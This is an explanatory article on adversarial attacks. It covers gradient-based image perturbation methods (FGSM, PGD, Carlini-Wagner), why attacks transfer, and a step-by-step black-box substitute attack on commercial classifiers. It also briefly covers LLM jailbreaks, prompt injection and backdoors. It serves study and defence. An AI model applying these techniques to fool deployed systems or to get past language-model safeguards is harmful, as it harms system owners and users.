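# Adversarial attacks on vision systems and large language models

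## What an adversarial attack is

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model fail by giving it an input or training data chosen for that purpose. The attacker might alter a photograph so that an image classifier mislabels it, word a request so that a chatbot answers something its developer trained it to refuse, or plant examples in a model's training data. The study of these attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 references in the field between 2021 and July 2024.

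An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term for photographs with changes too small to notice. Later writers extended it to sound, computer code and text.

Every classifier also makes ordinary mistakes. If one labels 95% of its test photographs correctly, its owner can expect it to get about one in twenty wrong in use, provided those photographs resemble the test set. An attacker searches for an input on which the model fails instead of picking photographs at random, and one such input may be enough. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a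 failure, and would probably call the system flawless.

Intent distinguishes an adversarial attack from an ordinary failure, since the resulting error can look identical. Placing stickers on a road sign so that a car's camera misreads it is an attack, while snow that covers the sign and causes the same misreading is not.

### Scores, loss and gradient

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, the brightness values of the pixels, and produces a score for each possible label. A final step usually turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier picks the label with the highest probability. For a photograph of a stop sign, the probabilities might be 0.90 for "stop sign", 0.07 for "speed limit" and 0.03 for all other labels combined.

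The loss is a number that measures how bad an output is, given the right label. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right label. In the example, this loss is 0.11. If the probability of "stop sign" fell to 0.10, the loss would rise to 2.3.

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, the internal numbers that turn inputs into scores. The training program decides which way to adjust them by computing a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. The same calculation can be applied to an image by holding the weights fixed and computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gives one number per pixel, which is positive if brightening that pixel raises the loss and negative if brightening it lowers the loss. An attacker who has these numbers can change every pixel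 slightly, all at once, in the direction that raises the loss.

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Gradients are harder to exploit in text than in images because tokens have no values between them. An attacker can change a pixel from 120 to 121 but has to replace a token with a different one, and the gradient gives only a rough indication of which one to choose.

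### How a language model comes to refuse

Language models are trained in several stages, and many attacks exploit gaps between them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. It picks up a wide range of abilities, including some its developer doesn't want it to have. In instruction tuning, the developer then trains the model on a much smaller set of requests paired with good replies, so that it answers a question where a pretrained model might continue the text. Safety training then teaches it to refuse certain requests.

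Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback for the later stages of training. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Developers use the same technique to train both helpfulness and refusal, so the boundary between instruction tuning and safety training is blurry in practice.

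Once the model is in use, an application's developer typically places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's input. The application may also add web pages, emails or database records. The model receives all of this as one stream of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security weaknesses in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and compare it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack that inserts commands into a database query.

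### What the attacker wants

Checking a claim that a model is "robust" requires a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a defence without one is either impossible or trivial to refute, because an attacker with no limits could rewrite the weights.

An untargeted attack on a classifier only has to produce a wrong label. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), where C is the classifier, y is the true label and x_adv is the altered input, it succeeds when C(x_adv) ≠ y. A targeted attack has to produce a particular label y\* that the attacker chooses, so it succeeds when C(x_adv) = y\*. Sometimes the attacker is interested in only one direction of error. For example, a malware author wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless, and gains nothing if a harmless program is classified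 as malicious.

Attackers can have a wider range of aims with language models. They may want a forbidden answer, such as instructions for a crime. If the model can send email or run commands, they may want to make it do something its user never asked for. The NIST taxonomy also covers attacks that disable a service or extract private data.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Some services return probabilities, while others return only the final label or text. Gray-box attacks are everything in between. For instance, the attacker may know the type of network but not its weights.

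A black-box attacker usually knows something about the target model. Biggio and Roli (2017) note in *Wild Patterns* that someone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and, if it classifies animals, that it learned from pictures of animals. The attacker can collect similar pictures, train a stand-in model, and build the attack on that. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was built on.

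Researchers usually test defences against a white-box attacker, even when real attackers would know less about the system. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that designers should assume the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only a key that is easy to replace. A defence that survives white-box attack should also survive black-box attack, but the converse does not hold.

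An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts for the particular model or defence at hand. Biggio and Roli give an example of why this matters. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to fool it. When the detector used a nonlinear classifier, their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files, and they suggested that the nonlinearity itself gave protection. But the success rate was low because the attack was weak, as their strategy suited linear classifiers. Biggio's group then evaded nonlinear classifiers by following the gradient of the classifier itself, and Šrndić and Laskov later used this new attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

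Adaptive attacks do not require access to the model's weights. An attacker can adapt by reading a chatbot's refusal and rephrasing the request.

### What the attacker may change, and by how much

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image, because an attacker who could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog would make the label "dog" correct. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and is measured with a norm, which reduces a list of changes to a single size. The two most common norms for images are ℓ∞ ("ell infinity"), the largest change to any single pixel, and ℓ2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.

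A three-pixel image with brightness values of 120, 60 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, can illustrate three ways of altering an image.

| Change to the three pixels | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +3, −4, 0 | 4 | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| +4, −4, +4 | 4 | √48 ≈ 6.9 |
| 0, +5, 0 | 5 | 5 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 4 rules out the change (0, +5, 0), because one pixel moves too far, but allows (+4, −4, +4). An ℓ2 budget of 5 allows the first change and rules out the second. A given ℓ∞ budget allows a larger ℓ2 change in a larger image. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 may shift each by 4, for an ℓ2 size of about 1,550.

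With a budget in place, robustness has an exact definition. For a model f, a loss L and a distance D, Carlini and colleagues give one common version as the worst-case loss, averaged over the data:

average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

Clean accuracy is the percentage of inputs that a model labels correctly when nobody interferes. Robust accuracy is the percentage it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each input within the budget. A few thousand samples are enough to estimate clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is much harder to estimate because finding the most damaging alteration to each input is usually intractable, so researchers use the best attack they have. If that attack is weak, the measured robust accuracy will be too high.

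Researchers use these budgets for convenience, and real attackers do not keep to them. A malware author can rewrite as much of a program as they like as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-based threat model "highly limited" but defend it because a model that fails under tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail under less restricted ones. Biggio and Roli object to searching for the smallest change that flips a label, because an attacker who could make a larger change would use all of it to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

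Text has no agreed equivalent of ε. Limits on the attacker usually concern access instead. For example, an attacker on a chat service can type anything but cannot edit the system prompt. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds computing effort to what a threat model should state.

### When the attacker acts

Most attacks happen after the model has been trained, and the attacker needs a way to get an input to it. In data poisoning, the attacker places chosen examples in the training data and may never touch the finished system. A backdoor attack combines the two. The poisoned data teach the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small mark on an image, and someone later supplies that trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only kind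 in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input.

### Errors and withheld abilities

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) stress in *Jailbroken* that such attacks differ in aim from attacks on classifiers. Someone attacking a classifier wants a wrong output, while someone jailbreaking a chatbot wants a competent answer that it would otherwise withhold. The model already has the ability from pretraining, and the attack gets past the refusal. Greater capability alone is therefore no reason to expect a model to be safer, since a successful jailbreak of a more capable model yields a better answer.

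The difference also complicates scoring. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or target requests on which an attack achieves its aim. With a classifier, the experimenter compares the output with the known label. A jailbreak has no known label, so a judge has to decide whether the reply counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a second language model, or a crude program that looks for stock phrases of refusal. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply as a success without grading its accuracy, so a stricter judge would have given a lower success rate for the same replies.

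Retries also distort the success rate. Suppose each try of an attack has an independent 5% chance of working on any request in a set. The success rate per try is 5%, but if the experimenter tries each request 50 times and counts it as broken when any try works, the rate is 92%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published claims about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on comparing rates that were counted in such different ways. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, likewise concludes that success rates under different threat models measure different risks and do not belong on one scale.

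### From spam filters to chatbots

Theoretical work on learning from maliciously corrupted data goes back to Kearns and Li in 1988, but practical attacks began with email. Around 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and then Lowd and Meek, showed that spammers could get past the linear classifiers of the day by misspelling a few words that the filter associated with spam and adding a few that it associated with legitimate mail. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to fool neural networks. Biggio's group came from computer security and wanted to evade detectors. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what deep image classifiers had learned, and found, contrary to their expectation, that a change too small to see could change the label. Their result drew so much attention that many later papers date the field from it, a mistake that Biggio and Roli correct. After OpenAI released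 ChatGPT in late 2022, many users with no training in machine learning began trading jailbreaks on social media.

The main kinds of adversarial attack differ in the attacker's point of entry and goal.

| Attack | Entry point | When | Usual aim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel changes | Image file given to a classifier | In use | Any wrong label, or a chosen one |
| Physical attack | Object in front of a camera | In use | Any wrong label, a chosen one, or no detection |
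| Jailbreak, written by hand or found by search | The user's own prompt | In use | Forbidden answer |
| Adversarial image for a vision-language model | Picture supplied alongside text | In use | Forbidden answer or hijacked action |
| Prompt injection | Web page, email or document that the model reads | In use | Hijacked action |
| Data poisoning | Training data | During training | General damage, or errors on chosen inputs |
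| Backdoor | Training data, then a trigger in the input | Both | Chosen behaviour whenever the trigger appears |

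## How small pixel changes alter an image classifier's answer

### The first search for a small change

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network assign it a label of their choice. Writing x for the image, r for the change, f for the classifier and l for the chosen label, they posed the problem like this:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

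Here ‖r‖₂ is the ℓ2 size of the change and m is the number of pixel values. The last condition keeps every pixel between 0 (black) and 1 (white), so the result is still a valid image.

The condition f(x + r) = l makes the problem hard, because a label either changes or doesn't and so provides no gradient to follow. They replaced it with a penalty and minimised this instead:

c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

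The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second shrinks as the network assigns a higher probability to the label l. The constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too large, the image changes too little to lose its old label, and if c is too small, it changes more than it needs to. The researchers tried different values of c to find the smallest change that worked. For each value, they minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that uses the gradient and an estimate of how the gradient is changing.

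"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports attacks on networks trained on handwritten digits, photographs from the large ImageNet collection, and frames from YouTube videos. For every image tried, a barely visible change altered the network's answer. One set of changes made AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". The average change across 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Digits needed larger changes, averaging about 0.06 per pixel, or 15 brightness steps, to bring two small networks down to 0% accuracy on their own training images.

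This surprised them because researchers had assumed that networks behave smoothly close to their training images. A photograph of a bus still shows a bus after a tiny change, so a network that had learned to recognise buses should still classify it as one. High accuracy on new photographs seemed to confirm this. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors might lie in "pockets" so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so finely scattered that there is one near every image. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers. A number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational, but there are rational numbers as close to it as you like. They said they had no deep understanding of how often such errors occur.

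They also calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives a limit of about 790,000 for the whole network. A low limit would have ruled out small changes being magnified enough to alter the label, but a high one doesn't prove that this happens.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected the idea of pockets and argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

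A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, written w·x. If an attacker adds a change η to the image, the new score is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. The most damaging change adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, which gives η = ε·sign(w). Every pixel change then raises the score. With n pixel values and weights of average absolute value m, the total shift is εmn. Because ε limits the change to each pixel but not the number of pixels changed, the shift can grow with the size of the image.

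For a 224-by-224 colour picture, n is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. Suppose the attacker changes each pixel value by one brightness step, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record, so that ε = 1/255, and suppose m is 0.01. Each change shifts the score by only about 0.00004, but together they shift it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the classifier turns its score s into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), this shift can raise its confidence that a picture shows a cat from 5% (s = −2.95) to 95% (s = +2.95). Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out.

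With the same ε and m, smaller images give the attacker much less to work with:

| Image | Pixel values | Shift in score | Probability, starting from 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.03 | 5.1% |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.12 | 5.6% |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 5.9 | 95% |

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave almost linearly because their designers want them to be easy to train. The popular ReLU unit, for example, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so it is linear on either side of zero. To check their argument, the researchers moved an image of a 4 steadily along one adversarial direction and plotted the network's scores for the ten digits. The scores followed a series of straight lines, and the wrong labels persisted over wide stretches. If adversarial examples lay only in small, scattered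 pockets, the label would have changed back and forth.

### The fast gradient sign method

This explanation led directly to a cheap attack. In a linear model the attacker copies the signs of the weights. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the image plays the same role close to that image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this change:

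η = ε·sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label, and ∇x is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and works backwards through the layers to get the gradient. Every pixel then moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If three pixels have gradients of 0.8, −0.02 and 0.3, they change by +ε, −ε and +ε. The second pixel affects the loss much less than the first, but it can still move the full distance because an ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately.

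To get a particular wrong label, the attacker computes the loss for that label and moves each pixel in the direction that lowers it. The targeted and untargeted versions each take one forward and one backward pass through the network, while L-BFGS needs many.

For a linear classifier with two labels, no change within the budget does more damage than the one this method finds. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They then attacked three models with more labels.

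| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The shallow softmax classifier is a linear model with ten outputs. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. These results date from 2014 and are of historical interest, since the models are small.

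The MNIST budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the change is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all pure ink or pure background, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget is on a different scale because they rescaled those pixel values first. Their ImageNet demonstration is closer to an invisible attack. A change of ε = 0.007 to a photograph altered the label given by GoogLeNet, a much larger network. They equate this ε to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after the network's rescaling.

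They found some support for the linear explanation in a highly nonlinear model, the radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. Under the same attack on MNIST, a shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. When they tried deeper networks with similar units, every one that resisted the attack also had a high error rate on its own training data.

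### Projected gradient descent

FGSM takes one large step using the gradient at the original image. If the loss curves, that gradient is out of date by the end of the step. The obvious remedy is to take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time, as Kurakin and colleagues did in 2016. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this approach in detail under the name projected gradient descent (PGD):

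x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α·sign(∇x J(θ, x^t, y)) )

x^t is the image after t steps and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which replaces an image outside the budget with the nearest one inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget this just means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. (The method is a "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

For example, a pixel might have an original brightness of 100, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2. The attack starts from a random point within the budget, say 103. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. If the gradient then turns negative because other pixels have changed, the pixel moves back to 106. FGSM would have moved it from 100 to 108 in a single step.

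On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 and limited the total change to each pixel to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of 2 with a limit of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. In both cases the steps add up to more than the limit, so the attack can reach the edge of the allowed region from the original image with steps to spare.

An attack that increases a classifier's loss step by step can get stuck at a minor peak. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tested how much the starting point matters by running projected gradient descent (PGD) from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. The runs ended at many different peaks, typically about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. From these experiments, the researchers conjectured that no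 attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that a much higher peak could exist somewhere that gradient methods rarely reach.

A single step is often enough against an ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues had an MNIST classifier with 99.2% clean accuracy, and FGSM cut it to 6.4%. The difference between the two methods is clearer on networks that someone has tried to protect. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images and then measured its accuracy in several ways:

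| Attack on the protected CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Someone who tested this network with FGSM alone would overstate its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

Ordinary training still gives no protection against strong attacks. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a standard CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0% against AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

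### The Carlini-Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD set a limit on the size of the change and try to increase the classifier's error as much as possible within it. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) returned to the original question of how small a change can be and still fool the classifier. They wanted a reliable way to test defences, and suspected that some defences looked good only because existing attacks failed for technical reasons.

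Their ℓ2 attack looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's score for label i before it converts scores into probabilities, and t is the label the attacker wants. The function f measures how far the target label's score is below the highest score among the other labels. If "stop sign" leads with a score of 6 and the target "speed limit" scores 2, then f is 4. With κ = 0, f falls to zero once the target catches up, and from then on the attack only minimizes the size of the change. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target leads by κ, which produces a more confident mistake.

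Using scores instead of probabilities makes a big difference. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f on MNIST. Three versions that used probabilities directly found an adversarial image for only 44% to 55% of randomly chosen targets, while the version based on scores always found one. The usual cross-entropy loss also always worked, but its changes were about 25% larger. Probabilities hardly change while the network is confident. In one measurement, the gradient was about half a million times larger near the adversarial image than near the original. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large later on, and the attack changed the label without keeping the pixel changes small.

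The attack also has to keep pixels between 0 and 1. If it simply clips them after each step, it can confuse optimisers that build up momentum from earlier steps. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each change as

δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) − xᵢ

and searched over w. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the altered pixel xᵢ + δᵢ always lies between 0 and 1, whatever value w takes.

A binary search sets the constant c, raising it when the attack fails to put more weight on changing the label, and lowering it when the attack succeeds to favour a smaller change. Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of this search, each with 10,000 steps of Adam, a common optimisation algorithm. They then rounded the pixels to whole brightness steps, since an image file can't store anything finer. When rounding weakened the attack, they could repair it by adjusting pixels one at a time.

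For the ℓ∞ version of their attack, Carlini and Wagner penalised every pixel that had changed by more than a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fell below it. Penalising only the largest change, which is the ℓ∞ size, would have made the search alternate between two pixels, shrinking the change to one while the change to the other grew. Another version minimises the number of altered pixels by running the ℓ2 attack, freezing the pixel that contributed least, and repeating until the attack fails.

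They then compared the ℓ∞ version with FGSM and with repeated small gradient steps, an attack much like PGD. The goal was to produce a randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives the average ℓ∞ size of the successful changes, with the attack success rate per image in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Repeated gradient steps | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
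| Carlini-Wagner | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |

Most of the improvement over FGSM comes from taking more than one step. When the attacker could pick the easiest wrong label on CIFAR-10, repeated gradient steps needed a change of 0.0078 and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 0.0092, although they describe their attacks as never worse than earlier ones. Their advantage was larger for ℓ2 changes. To get any wrong label on ImageNet, their attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, an earlier attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and takes a step.

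On ImageNet, an average ℓ∞ change of 0.004 was enough to produce some wrong label. That is one brightness step out of 255, so the attacker only needs to alter the last binary digit of each pixel value. Finding changes this small took about ten times as long as running repeated gradient steps, though no image took more than a few minutes.

### Where the linear explanation falls short

The linear explanation has trouble accounting for the gap between one step and many. On a linear model with two labels, a single step works as well as any number of steps. On ImageNet, however, FGSM reached its target 2% of the time, while repeated steps reached it 99% of the time. Part of this gap comes from having 1,000 labels, because the best direction changes as different labels score highest, but curvature in the network also contributes. Mądry and colleagues found successful changes that pointed partly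 against the gradient at the original image. Such changes could not raise the loss if it were linear. They also found that successful changes matched the gradient less closely as the budget grew. For small budgets, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find much the same images as PGD.

Carlini and Wagner, however, found that the target label's score rose almost linearly along the straight path from an original image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9 over 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. So a network can be nearly linear along that path, even though the gradient at the start is a poor guide to finding it.

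Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the εmn argument. They argued that a larger image lets the attacker shift the score more, but the ordinary score w·x also grows with the number of pixels, so the shift is no larger in proportion. To test this, they enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version to tell 3s from 7s. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making either one misclassify 99% of the digits took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel, even though the larger images had 50 times as many pixels.

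Their objection depends on how well the weights match the image. An enlarged digit has the same content as the original, and a trained classifier's weights match that content, so the ordinary score grows in step with the attacker's shift. An untrained network's weights are random, so their contributions to the ordinary score mostly cancel, while the attacker's changes still add up. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many common network designs before training, vulnerability to small changes grows with the square root of the number of inputs. This growth is slower than εmn suggests because designers usually start with smaller weights when there are more inputs. If the weights in the worked example had a mean size of 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, the shift would be 1.5 instead of 5.9, enough to raise a probability from 32% to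 68%.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a related result for random convolutional networks, the type most associated with images. Their networks choose between two labels according to whether the output is positive or negative. The core of the proof is a linear argument:

- The output for a given image is very likely to lie between −a and a, for some constant a.
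- The gradient at that image is very likely to have a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient is very likely to change by no more than C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3.

Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore moves the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which takes it past zero and flips the label. A single gradient step also succeeds with a probability of at least 95%, though this is harder to prove. For typical images, the ℓ2 size of the step is on the order of the image's ℓ2 size divided by the square root of the number of inputs. This is good support for the linear explanation, but only for networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth units. Training could make networks more or less vulnerable.

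Tanay and Griffin also built a case where a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Their images were 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and solid black or solid white in the right. The classifier learned to ignore the noise and give equal weight to every pixel on the right. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half from black past mid-grey towards white, and a person would then agree with the new label. This shows that a linear classifier and an image with many pixels aren't enough to produce adversarial examples.

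They argued that, even on MNIST, fooling a linear model is a different phenomenon from fooling a deep network. The change that makes a linear classifier label a 3 as a 7 is plainly visible and looks roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, whereas the changes that fool deep networks on ImageNet are invisible and look like noise.

Tanay and Griffin explain this vulnerability by the position of the boundary between labels. Real images occupy a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary can separate the classes well within that part and still lie very close to the images along directions in which real images hardly vary. They called this boundary tilting. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) describes how to produce it on purpose. The experimenters took a linear classifier for 3s and 7s with weights w and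 added k·u to the weights, where u is a direction in which digit images barely vary. As they raised k, accuracy on ordinary digits stayed the same, but smaller and smaller changes along u were enough to fool the classifier. So high accuracy on ordinary images does not limit how vulnerable a classifier can be. The experiment does not show whether deep networks tilt this way during normal training, and Tanay and Griffin's mathematical analysis covers only linear classifiers.

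Evidence also weighs against the idea that less linear networks would be safer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), a study of what classifiers learn from images, says local linearity is "not sufficient" to explain what happens in practice and cites earlier evidence that less linear classifiers are no more robust.

Salvatore and colleagues measured how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each label. They started with random noise, followed the gradient until a network assigned at least 90% confidence to a label such as "cat", and repeated this many times. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a single class varied in about 10 by the same measure. If the images that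 a network confidently labels "cat" fill nearly the whole space, any photograph of a dog or a truck has one of them close by.

Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, as this account predicts. Even in the most robust network, the regions had about 250 dimensions. This is only a correlation, however, and the number of dimensions alone does not determine how far a region is from an image. That distance could be calculated only in a simplified model in which each region is an ellipsoid. In that model, the average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's number of dimensions rose from a few to all 3,072.

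## Why an attack made for one model often works on another

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can build an adversarial image using a stand-in model and then send it to the target. Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that such images often fool networks that have a different design or were trained on different images. Because attacks transfer between models, keeping a model's weights secret gives only limited protection.

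Some researchers report transfer rates for untargeted attacks and others for targeted attacks, which are harder to transfer.

### Building a substitute

Training a good classifier usually takes a large collection of labelled images, which an attacker may not have. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got around this by having the target label the images for them. Their attacker can submit any image but sees only the winning label, with no probabilities. The attack has six steps:

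1. Collect a few images typical of the task, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Choose a type of network that suits the task. This will be the substitute.
3. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute on the images and those labels.
5. Use the substitute to create new images, add them to the collection, and repeat steps 3 to 5 several times.
6. Attack the substitute with a gradient method, and send the resulting images to the target.

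In step 5, the attacker makes a new image from each old one:

x_new = x + λ·sign(∇x F_label(x))

F_label is the substitute's output for the label that the target gave x, and λ is the step size. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the target's labels for them help locate the boundaries between classes. Papernot and colleagues also tried random noise, but substitutes trained that way learned nothing useful.

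Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. To save queries, the attacker can double the collection for a few rounds and then add a fixed number of new images per round. Three doubling rounds followed by seven rounds of 400 images take 100 × 2³ + 400 × 7 = 3,600 queries, compared with 102,400 for ten doubling rounds.

A substitute can be a mediocre classifier and still produce images that fool the target model. The researchers tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on handwritten digits without revealing the classifier's design. MetaMind's classifier had an accuracy of 94.97%. A substitute that started from 150 digits had an accuracy of only 81.20%, but 84.24% of the images made from it with FGSM fooled MetaMind's classifier. When the researchers started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's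 accuracy was 67.00%, and 78.72% of the images fooled MetaMind's classifier.

They repeated the attack on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or logistic regression (a simple linear model) as the substitute. The table gives the percentage of attacked digits that each service mislabelled.

| Queries to train the substitute | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
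| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, chosen more efficiently | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Both services were easy targets. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was itself a logistic regression, and both already mislabelled about 8% of unaltered digits. The attacks also allowed large changes to each pixel, up to ε = 0.3, or nearly a third of the range from black to white. On a digit classifier that the researchers trained themselves, the transfer rate fell from 85.22% at ε = 0.5 to 22.35% at ε = 0.25.

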